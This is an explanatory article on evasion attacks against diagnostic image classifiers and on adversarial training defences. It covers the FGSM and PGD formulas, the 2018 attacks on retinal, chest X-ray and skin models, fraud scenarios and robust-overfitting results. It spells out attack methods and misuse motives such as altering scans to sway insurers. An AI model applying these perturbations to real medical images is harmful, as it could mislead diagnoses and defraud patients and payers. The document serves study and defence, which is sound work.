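# Adversarial Training of Medical Image Classifiers Against Evasion Attacks

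## Evasion attacks on diagnostic image classifiers

A diagnostic image classifier is a program that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a retinal photograph, and returns a score for each of a fixed set of diagnoses. Most are deep neural networks, which compute the scores through a series of simple arithmetic operations. These operations use millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers tune on large collections of images already labeled with a diagnosis.

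An attacker can make a diagnostic image classifier return a wrong diagnosis by slightly altering an image, and the alteration can be too faint for a radiologist to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. An evasion attack uses such an image against a classifier that has already been trained, without changing the model. Adversarial training, the defence that has received the most attention, includes adversarial examples in the training data with their correct labels. How well it works depends on which adversarial examples the training data includes and which ones an attacker later uses.

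### From a scan to a score

A computer holds a greyscale scan as a grid of brightness values. Software usually rescales these to lie between 0 and 1, and the result is the input x. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has three such grids and therefore 150,528 values. The network f, with parameters θ, turns x into one raw number z_k for each class k. A last step, the softmax, converts the raw numbers into positive scores that add up to 1:

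$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest score is the classifier's diagnosis.

Training usually measures how wrong a network's scores are with the cross-entropy loss, L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y, where p_y is the score given to the correct class y. If that score is 0.95, the loss is about 0.05; if it is 0.05, the loss is about 3. The loss gradient gives, for each number in the calculation, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly and everything else stayed fixed. During training, the software computes the gradient with respect to the parameters and changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Because both use the same method to compute gradients, anyone who can train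 a network can also carry out the attack.

### Evasion, poisoning and fabrication

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the formal definition. An adversarial example of an image x with label y is

$$\hat{x} = x + \delta \quad \text{with} \quad f_\theta(\hat{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, \hat{x}) \leq \epsilon$$

where δ is the change, d is a distance between images, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest distance allowed.

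Poisoning attacks corrupt the model itself by adding manipulated images to its training data, whereas evasion attacks target a model already in use. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a 2021 review for radiology, makes the same distinction. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a January 2026 analysis, describes a hypothetical case in which an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and the resulting classifier misses early lung cancers more often in certain groups of patients.

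Fabrication is different again because the image is not an altered version of a real scan. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* (August 2026) imagines intruders who break into a hospital's PACS (the archive that stores and distributes its scans) and insert 47 synthetic images, one of which leads to a needless biopsy. A classifier that flagged the fake nodule would have described the image correctly. Adversarial training targets evasion, and testing robustness to evasion does not measure robustness to the other two attacks.

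### The budget and the attacker's knowledge

Work on adversarial training mostly measures the size of a perturbation δ by the largest change to any pixel value, called the ℓ∞ norm. A budget of ε then means that |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i. Image files commonly store brightness as integers from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as k/255. At ε = 4/255, a pixel at level 100 may end anywhere from 96 to 104, and every pixel may change at once.

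This budget is a proxy for invisibility, and attackers need not stay within it. A claim of robustness at 4/255 covers only changes of up to four levels per pixel. A patch attack changes one region by any amount and leaves most of the image alone. Other attacks use image generators to produce realistic alterations, and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) warns that defences built around pixel-level changes may be inadequate against them.

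Attackers also differ in what they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker, who lacks the parameters, can submit many images and observe how the output changes. Another black-box method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the altered image on a different model, the source model, and then submits it to the target. Transfer attacks often work between medical models. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) acknowledges that the white-box setting is a worst case, although openly available network designs make black-box attacks easier.

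Studies commonly report both clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack has altered them within a stated budget. The choice of attack matters as much as the budget, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Measured robust accuracy can therefore overstate accuracy against the best possible attack, especially when the attack used is weak.

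### FGSM and PGD

The attacker's problem is to find the δ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. For a very small change, the loss is close to L(θ, x, y) + Σ δ_i g_i, where g_i is the gradient at pixel i. Each term in that sum is largest when δ_i uses the whole budget in the direction of the sign of g_i. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

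$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The loss rises by roughly ε Σ|g_i|. Each value contributes little, but the sum runs over all 150,528 values of the image described above. Goodfellow explains adversarial examples this way: networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so many tiny changes to a high-dimensional input add up to a large effect. Dong and colleagues also describe a later account by Ilyas and colleagues, in which attacks exploit patterns that networks learn because they predict the label in the training data, but that are easy to disturb.

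The straight-line approximation gets worse as the change grows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and computing the gradient afresh after each one:

$$\hat{x}^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon)}\Big(\hat{x}^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\hat{x}^{t}} L(\theta, \hat{x}^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α. The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, a pixel whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the edge in four steps and stays there, while a pixel whose gradient changes sign reverses direction. FGSM is a single step with α = ε, starting from the original image.

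Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, attacked a pathology model, a large network pre-trained on tissue images, that classified unaltered tissue patches with 97.4% accuracy. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 67.2%, and their own iterative attack, built on PGD, reduced it to 12.3%. The iterative attack also optimized a different objective, so its extra steps may not account for the whole difference.

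### The 2018 attacks on three medical classifiers

On April 11, 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced its approval of the first computer-vision algorithm that can make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. Four days later, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) released *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, which brought evasion attacks to the attention of the medical field. They built three classifiers modeled on well-known published ones and attacked all three.

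The first classifier detected diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) of grade 2 or worse in retinal photographs from a public Kaggle competition. The second detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays from the ChestX-Ray14 collection. The third separated melanoma from benign moles in images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Each was a ResNet-50, a standard network, pretrained on everyday photographs and then fine-tuned on the medical images. The team held out 12% to 15% of the data for testing and split the retinal and chest images by patient.

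The PGD attack ran for 20 steps at ε = 0.02 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, or about 5/255. For the black-box version, the team computed the altered images on an independently trained network of the same design, then used them to attack the original model. They also tried adversarial patches and, as a control, pasted ordinary patches cut from the images the model had scored highest for the target class. The table gives accuracy, with AUROC in brackets. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means the classifier ranks every pair wrongly.

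| Test images | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
| PGD, transfer | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
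| Adversarial patch, transfer | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |

The models failed completely under white-box attack, with an average confidence of 100% in their wrong answers. They did nearly as badly under transfer attack, though the shared network design favoured the attacker and the models were undefended. Accuracy figures in this field can mislead. In the control row, ordinary patches left the chest X-ray classifier with 92.1% accuracy but an AUROC barely above chance, which can happen only when one class makes up most of the test set.

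Smaller perturbation budgets also reduce accuracy. An April 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, cites accuracies of 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammography and 6.4% on MRI at ε = 0.004 (about 1/255).

### Who might gain, and where a scan could change

Concern about evasion attacks on diagnostic classifiers rests as much on financial incentives as on mathematics. Finlayson and colleagues put US health spending at about $3.3 trillion in 2016 and cited an estimate of medical fraud as high as $272 billion for 2011. They then asked who would profit if insurers or regulators began to rely on classifiers.

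A dermatologist paid per procedure could add noise to photographs of harmless moles so that an insurer's classifier approves their removal. The paper bases this example on a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year sentence after performing more than three thousand unnecessary operations. A drug company could alter the scans used to measure tumour size in a trial. An insurer required to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms retinopathy could add noise to mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations.

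Finlayson and colleagues argue that an insurer can detect when a fraudster submits another patient's scan, because retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints and can be compared with the patient's earlier images. A faintly perturbed scan of the right patient passes this check. Fraud is also harder to prove in borderline cases, where specialists disagree and no reviewer could show that the classifier's answer was wrong.

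Attacks are possible throughout the imaging chain. An ophthalmologist could fix an adversarial patch to the camera lens before capture. Afterward, someone with access to the archive, the image-processing software or the network connections between systems could alter the file before it reaches the classifier, and an insurer could alter it after receiving it. The kind of PGD noise used in 2018 must be computed separately for each image, so the attacker needs digital access to every image. Wang and colleagues removed that obstacle for pathology with a single pattern, computed once and added to every image, which cut accuracy on unseen tissue patches to 12.3%. Noise that they computed for individual tissue patches left accuracy on other patches at 95.0%. Their perturbation budget was larger, at 20/255.

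In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues proposed a defence that does not change the classifier. The scanner would store a hash of each image when capturing it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Investigators could later compare the stored hash with the hash of the image that the classifier received. This would expose any alteration made after capture, but not a patch on the lens, which would already affect the captured image.

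### Whether the threat is real

In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, published alongside the *Science* article, Finlayson (2019) wrote that he did not think attacks on imaging systems were "that realistic today", because he could find no insurer or regulator that used computer vision to approve anything. He expected that to change, but thought that even then doctors would sooner rotate an image, or pick the most favourable of several shots, than submit altered pixels. He considered hacking diagnostics to hurt people unlikely, and compared it to pacemaker hacks, which had been possible for over a decade though few people had attempted them. He ranked adversarial attacks "nowhere close" to the top of the dangers of medical machine learning, well behind models that fail on new patient populations.

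The condition that he found missing in 2019 may now hold in dentistry. In Dentistry Today, an industry expert describes how Pearl AI software detected fraudulent billing in cases that depended on X-rays. The same article reports a US case in which a federal court affirmed evidence of a manipulated X-ray that showed tooth decay where there was none. The motive to alter a real scan for a false diagnosis therefore exists. But the alteration was a visible picture of decay, not noise computed to fool a classifier. Fraudsters also have easier options that don't require altering an image. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) describes language models that write up procedures that never took place.

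Tom Slee, a writer on technology, objected to the word "attack" itself. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, defines a workaround as an input crafted to make a model correct a mistake, the reverse of an adversarial example. The two are easy to tell apart in a laboratory, where every image has a known label, but clinicians may not know whether a particular mole is malignant, so a doctor who nudges the input towards "malignant" could be creating either a workaround or an adversarial example. Slee concluded that hashing images and policing changes would suppress the workarounds that let clinicians get past a system's errors, and that treating doctors as the likely attackers adopts the insurer's point of view.

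The second complaint is only partly fair, since the 2018 paper did cast an insurer as an attacker. The first is strong for billing codes, where the *Science* article describes a grey zone between fraud and good practice, and for choices such as camera angle. It is weaker for gradient noise, which the *Science* article calls overt fraud. A clinician who believes the classifier is wrong has little reason to run PGD on the image when an appeal or a second photograph would do. Slee's point does show that robust accuracy assumes the recorded label is correct. It counts every departure from that label as an error, so the measure is unreliable when the label is doubtful.

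The *Science* article stated in 2019 that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care, and more recent work does not clearly document any. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) calls the threats "not merely theoretical" but supports this only with a list of research demonstrations. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* describes what an attacker "could theoretically" do after gaining access to the data, and the synthetic nodule in *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* is part of an explicitly invented scenario. The lack of known cases offers only limited reassurance, because a successful evasion leaves a scan that looks normal and an output that resembles an ordinary mistake. Without a hash from the moment of capture, a hospital would have little to investigate.

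Reviews from the past year treat evasion as one security risk among several. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025) list patient harm, operational disruption and loss of trust as potential consequences. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (May 2026) adds that cloud services and automated data exchange may make intrusion easier, and that the literature still describes security standards for imaging unevenly. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (October 2026) discusses adversarial inputs alongside data poisoning and manipulated prompts, and mostly recommends ordinary computer security measures: restricted access, logging and recovery plans.

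Finlayson gave another reason to study these attacks, which holds even if there are no attackers. Adversarial examples measure how a model performs on the worst input near a real one. A classifier that changes its answer when every pixel shifts by an invisible amount has not learned what a radiologist would mean by a collapsed lung, and Finlayson thought this mattered in deciding whether to trust such a system wherever safety is at stake.

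## How standard adversarial training works

Finlayson and colleagues reduced the accuracy of three diagnostic classifiers to zero with only 20 PGD steps per image. Standard adversarial training runs the same kind of attack at every update. It generates PGD examples against the current network, pairs them with the correct diagnoses, and trains the network on them.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used an early version of adversarial training, with an even mix of unaltered images and FGSM examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) replaced FGSM with the stronger PGD attack, trained on the altered images alone, and wrote the goal as a single formula. The name "adversarial training" also covers a way of training image generators in which two networks compete. Wiyatno,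 Xu and colleagues (2019) distinguish the two in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. Only the defence is relevant here.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

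E is the average over images x and labels y from the data distribution D. Inside the brackets, the attacker picks the change δ within the budget that most increases the loss for one image. Outside the brackets, training picks the parameters θ that minimize the average of these worst losses. If that average were close to zero, almost no allowed change to any image could fool the network.

This would be a guarantee if software could find the true maximum, but for a deep network it usually can't. PGD may miss the worst change, so training may minimise an underestimate of the worst-case loss. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at altered images that lay far apart, yet their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers.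 The team conjectured that a network robust to PGD would also resist any other attack that relies on the gradient of the loss, but accepted that isolated worse images might exist. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) states that a model will be only as robust as the attack used to train it.

The outer half of training updates the parameters using a gradient computed on a fixed altered image. This gradient might point the wrong way, because the worst image changes as the parameters change. Danskin's theorem justifies holding the image fixed for smooth functions, since at a true maximum a small shift in the worst image has almost no effect on the loss. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold for neural networks, because many of their units have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and found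 that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

### One training step on a batch of scans

Suppose a team is training a classifier to detect pneumothorax, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and ten PGD steps of 1/255. One update on 32 chest X-rays works as follows.

1. The software loads the 32 scans with their labels and applies any routine augmentation, such as small shifts and crops.
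2. To each pixel it adds a random number between −4/255 and 4/255.
3. Holding the parameters fixed, it runs the ten PGD steps on all 32 scans, also keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.
4. It runs the finished altered scans through the network with their original labels and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, averaged over the batch.
5. It updates the parameters with that gradient, then discards the altered scans.

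The network has changed by the next pass through the data, so the software attacks each X-ray again from a new random starting point.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compares networks with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The network with ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 95.0% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% under a 20-step PGD attack. Mądry's adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under the same attack. Its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM and 50.0% against seven-step PGD.

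Shafahi and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images and found it smooth after adversarial training. This is evidence against gradient masking, a fault in which uninformative gradients make gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples remain. With a large budget of 30/255, images altered to fool adversarially trained networks often looked to a person like the class that the network mistook them for.

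The network also needs enough capacity. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could assign every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. They attributed this to the more complicated boundary between classes needed to keep a margin around every image.

### A linear example

We can calculate the effect of this training exactly for a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each pixel x_i by a weight w_i, adds the results and a constant b, and returns a score s. Its predicted probability of disease is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 means 50%.

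Take a greyscale scan of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 50,176 values, and let the mean absolute weight be 0.005. An attacker who wants to lower the score darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full budget. With ε = 2/255, the score falls by

$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \frac{2}{255}\times 50{,}176\times 0.005 \approx 1.97$$

A scan that scored +1.5 (a disease probability of 0.82) now scores about −0.47 (0.39). The diagnosis switches from diseased to healthy, although no pixel changed by more than two brightness levels out of 255 and the average pixel contributed only about 0.00004 to the change in score.

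Now train this classifier on such images. Write the label y as +1 for disease and −1 for health. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e^(−y·s)). Since the attacker can always move the score by ε Σ|w_i| in the wrong direction, the adversarial loss is

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\epsilon\textstyle\sum_i|w_i| \;-\; y\cdot s\big)\Big)$$

The sum of the absolute weights now appears in the loss, so training pushes it down. If the scan's clean score stayed at 1.5, the sum would have to fall from 251 to below 191 for the diagnosis to stay the same under attack. Training therefore shrinks the weights that add little evidence, because thousands of faint pixel patterns, each slightly useful, together let an attacker change the score by a large amount.

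L1 regularization discourages large weights by adding a multiple of Σ|w_i| to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training differs because its penalty is inside the logarithm and fades once the classifier has a comfortable margin. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of the push on the weights is 0.61 for the scan above and about 0.002 for a scan with a clean score of 8. An L1 penalty pushes equally hard in both cases. In their MNIST experiments, adversarial training worked with a budget of about 64/255, but an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer kept training error above 5%.

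Shrinking the weights is the only way to make a linear classifier robust, but this also weakens its response to real disease. A deep network can, in principle, keep its output nearly constant under small changes to each scan while still producing different outputs for different scans.

### How it differs from augmentation, noise and a fixed stock

Ordinary data augmentation also trains on altered images with unchanged labels, but its alterations do not depend on the network. They imitate variation expected in use, such as a patient standing slightly off-centre. The software computes PGD examples from the network's current weaknesses, and such images would hardly ever arise by accident. Most teams use both methods, as in the first step of the procedure above.

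Training on random noise of the same size is a poor substitute for training on adversarial examples. If every weight in the linear example has magnitude 0.005, randomly adding or subtracting 2/255 at each pixel typically moves the score by about 0.009, because the contributions mostly cancel. The attack moves it 224 times as far. Goodfellow and colleagues tested noise training on MNIST using FGSM at about 64/255. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, and two networks trained with random noise of the same size misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on FGSM examples cut the error to 17.9%. Because the test used a one-step attack, it gives little evidence of how well FGSM training would hold up against PGD.

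Standard adversarial training computes new adversarial examples throughout training. Attacking a finished classifier once and training on the stored scans would take less computation, but the network would soon classify most of those scans correctly while remaining vulnerable to new adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues computed seven-step PGD examples on a network with ordinary training and tested them on an adversarially trained copy, which labelled 86.0% correctly, against 87.3% for unaltered images. When they computed the examples on the adversarially trained network itself, it labelled 50.0% correctly.

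### What it costs

Each PGD step requires one forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update requires one more. Ten steps therefore mean about eleven gradient passes per update instead of one, so a two-hour fine-tuning run takes roughly a day. The extra computation happens only during training, and the finished classifier processes a new scan as quickly as before.

In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shafahi and colleagues, ordinary training took 780 minutes and seven-step adversarial training took 5,418. For adversarial training on ImageNet, a much larger collection of everyday photographs, earlier teams had used 53 and 128 graphics processors. Shafahi and colleagues reduced the computation with a method called "free" adversarial training, which uses the gradients from a single backward pass to update both the pixels and the parameters. It repeats each batch several times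 so that the alteration can build up, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the data. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes. Robust accuracy was 46.8%, slightly higher than the seven-step network's 45.8%, and clean accuracy was 86.0%. Using this method, they trained an ImageNet classifier in about two days on four processors.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) cut training time further with techniques from speed competitions, such as lower-precision arithmetic and schedules that need fewer passes through the data. Seven-step training on CIFAR-10 then took 69 minutes and reached 50.7% robust accuracy. Single-step training from a random starting point took 12 minutes and reached 46.1%, although robust accuracy can collapse to zero if the step is too large. A hospital team fine-tuning one classifier on a few thousand scans is limited more by the number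 of scans than by computing time.

### Robust overfitting

Overfitting means that a network keeps improving on its training images while getting worse on new ones. It rarely does much harm in ordinary training of large networks, and practitioners commonly train for as long as they can. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that it does more harm in adversarial training. Robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through, soon after the software first reduces the size of its parameter updates, and then falls while the robust loss on the training images keeps improving. The table gives the paper's results against PGD, converted from error rates.

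| Images | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The best figures are somewhat inflated because the team picked the peak using the test images, but the drop is too large for that to explain. Neither smoother schedules nor larger networks prevented the drop.

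The best remedy was early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the version of the network that scores highest. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this in 2014, when they noticed that the error on adversarial validation images was still changing after the ordinary validation error had leveled off. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on the weights and two kinds of augmentation, and none beat early stopping. Adding unlabeled images produced better networks at some points in training, but the results varied widely from one point to the next.

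Robust overfitting may be worse on small medical datasets. Dong and colleagues argue that scarce and unbalanced data raise the risk of overfitting in medical imaging, though this is a general argument and not a measurement of robust overfitting. This is plausible because a robust network has to give the right answer throughout a region around each scan, which is harder to learn from few examples, and large networks can fit their training images almost perfectly even under attack. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy reached nearly 100% on the training images but was far lower on test images. Dataset size cannot be the only factor, however, because ImageNet has over a million images and lost more to robust overfitting than CIFAR-10, which has 60,000.

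Early stopping is also harder with few scans. Suppose a validation set contains 40 scans with pneumothorax, and the classifier gets about half of them right under attack. The standard error of that figure is about 8 percentage points, as large as the whole drop on CIFAR-10. Testing each version of the network on the same 40 scans cancels some of the noise, but a team could still easily keep the wrong version. Holding out more scans would make the estimate more precise but leave fewer for training.

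### TRADES and MART

Two widely used methods keep the PGD loop and change the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that robust error has two parts. One is the share of images that the network gets wrong before any attack. The other, the boundary error, is the share that it gets right but that lie within the budget of a point where its answer changes. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy has a boundary error of 30%. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

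$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = -\log p_y(x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)$$

Here p(x) and p(x̂) are the model's class probabilities for the unaltered and altered images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ_k p_k(x) log(p_k(x)/p_k(x̂)), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. For the scan in the linear example, whose probability of disease dropped from 0.82 to 0.39, the divergence is about 0.39. The first term is low when the model classifies unaltered scans correctly, and the second is low when its predictions change little under attack. PGD searches for the image that maximises the second term, starting from a little random noise because the gradient of that term is zero at the original image.

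The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to about 8/255, raising β from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 44.7% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%. The second term does not use the label, so the model can also train on unlabeled scans. This is useful in medical imaging, where having specialists label scans is expensive.

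Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES with a larger network, against 47.0% for Mądry's. Rice and colleagues then showed that most of this gap came from when training stopped. Standard adversarial training reached 56.8% with early stopping, and TRADES fell to 49.4% without it. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that differences in setup also affected the comparison. The two teams had used different penalties on the weights, different random starting points for PGD, and different settings for batch normalization (a step that rescales values inside the network) while computing the altered images. TRADES reliably adds explicit control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but its advantage in robust accuracy over a well-tuned standard run is doubtful.

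MART, or misclassification-aware adversarial training, comes from Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. Its starting point is that some training images are wrong before any attack. The team trained a network on CIFAR-10, set aside the 13% of training images that it misclassified and an equal number that it got right, and retrained it with one group left unaltered. Leaving the misclassified images unaltered cut robustness drastically, while doing the same to the correctly classified group cut it only slightly. Adding a KL term for the misclassified images helped more than adding one for the others. MART builds this into the loss:

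$$L_{\text{MART}} = -\log p_y(\hat{x}) - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\hat{x})\Big) + \beta\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)$$

The usual PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss produces the altered image x̂. The first term is that same loss, and the second penalises a high score for the most likely wrong class. The factor 1 − p_y(x) gives the KL term the most weight where the network is wrong on the unaltered image. This factor is 0.18 for the scan with a probability of 0.82, and 0.7 for a diseased scan that the network scored at 0.3. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) used β = 6.

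Many diagnostic classifiers have only two classes. The score of the wrong class is then one minus the score of the right one, so the second term of MART's classification loss equals the first and only doubles it. This reduces MART to standard adversarial training with a KL term that gives more weight to scans the network finds hard. In medical data these will include scans with doubtful or mistaken labels, and the doubled loss still pushes the network towards those labels.

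### More training images

Work on general images has also tried to reduce robust overfitting by enlarging the training set. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added 20 million CIFAR-10 images generated by a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic pictures. Without these images, robust accuracy peaked at around epoch 86 of 400 (an epoch is one pass through the data), so early stopping was valuable. When they were added, the network was most robust at the end of training, and early stopping gained almost nothing. The network also needed longer training with the added images, because short runs left it underfitted.

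This is the best evidence that robust overfitting is largely caused by a shortage of data, and it supports the concern about small medical collections. The method is harder to apply in medicine because a generator trained on a few thousand scans can only recombine what those scans contain, and each generated image needs a correct diagnosis as its label. For CIFAR-10, a generated truck only has to look like a truck, but a convincing generated X-ray can show a collapsed lung and still be labeled healthy.

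## Ensemble adversarial training

Single-step adversarial training replaces the computationally intensive PGD attack with one gradient step, which first made adversarial training feasible on a dataset as large as ImageNet. But a network can meet the single-step training objective by making that one step ineffective while remaining vulnerable to other attacks. Ensemble adversarial training addresses this by generating some of the adversarial images on other, fixed networks, whose gradients training cannot change. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) identified the problem and proposed this solution.

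### How training can weaken its own attack

With FGSM as the attack, single-step training looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(\theta,\ x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\ y\big)\Big]$$

The parameters θ determine both how the network classifies the altered image and the gradient that produces the image. Two very different networks can therefore reach a low training loss. One is robust, meaning that no image within the budget has a high loss. The other has a loss surface that a single gradient approximates poorly, so FGSM produces an image with a far lower loss than the worst image within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate global minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

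Suppose a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and adding a certain pattern of pixel changes would hide the collapse from the network. Adding the pattern at a strength of 16 brightness levels raises the loss from 0.05 to 3, while subtracting it leaves the loss near 0.05. FGSM would normally add it. But if training reshapes the loss so that it falls slightly over the first brightness level before climbing to 3, the gradient at the original scan points towards subtraction. FGSM then subtracts the pattern at the full 16 levels, and the training loss stays low even though adding the pattern would still fool the network.

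This is a case of gradient masking. Wiyatno and colleagues list other causes of masking, including gradients that shrink to zero, random operations, and operations that software cannot differentiate. They add that several defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 soon turned out to rely on masking.

Tramèr's team looked for the fault in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with Step-LL, a one-step attack, at budgets of up to 16/256 (almost exactly 16/255). Step-LL is a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely. In a classifier with two diagnoses, the least likely class is the one the network did not predict, so Step-LL is the same as FGSM whenever the network's original diagnosis is correct.

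The team compared the loss that Step-LL reached with the loss that an iterative attack reached from the same image. The ratio averaged 19% over 1,000 test images for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained version. For Inception ResNet v2, it fell from 17% to 8%, and on MNIST it fell to zero for two of the network designs. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, also fell from 0.13 to 0.02 on Inception v3. The gradients were larger on average in the adversarially trained network (0.17 against 0.10), so they had not vanished, but they had become a poor guide to where the loss was high.

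### Transferred images and a random first step

Tramèr and colleagues found that an adversarially trained Inception v3 made more errors on Step-LL images transferred from other models than on white-box ones. This is unexpected because a white-box attacker knows everything a transfer attacker knows and more, so a white-box attack should do at least as much damage. The model misclassified 22.0% of unaltered images and 26.6% of those altered by white-box Step-LL at 16/255. When they computed the Step-LL images on an undefended Inception v4 instead, the error rose to 36.3%. Three other source models produced errors between 35.2% and 35.9%.

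Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step attacks broke their network but transferred poorly, and concluded that the network should resist black-box attackers. The transfer results contradict that conclusion. They also show that training had weakened the attack itself, so the network had done more than memorise it. Step-LL images computed on the adversarially trained network were weak against other networks too, causing a 31.1% error on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for images computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

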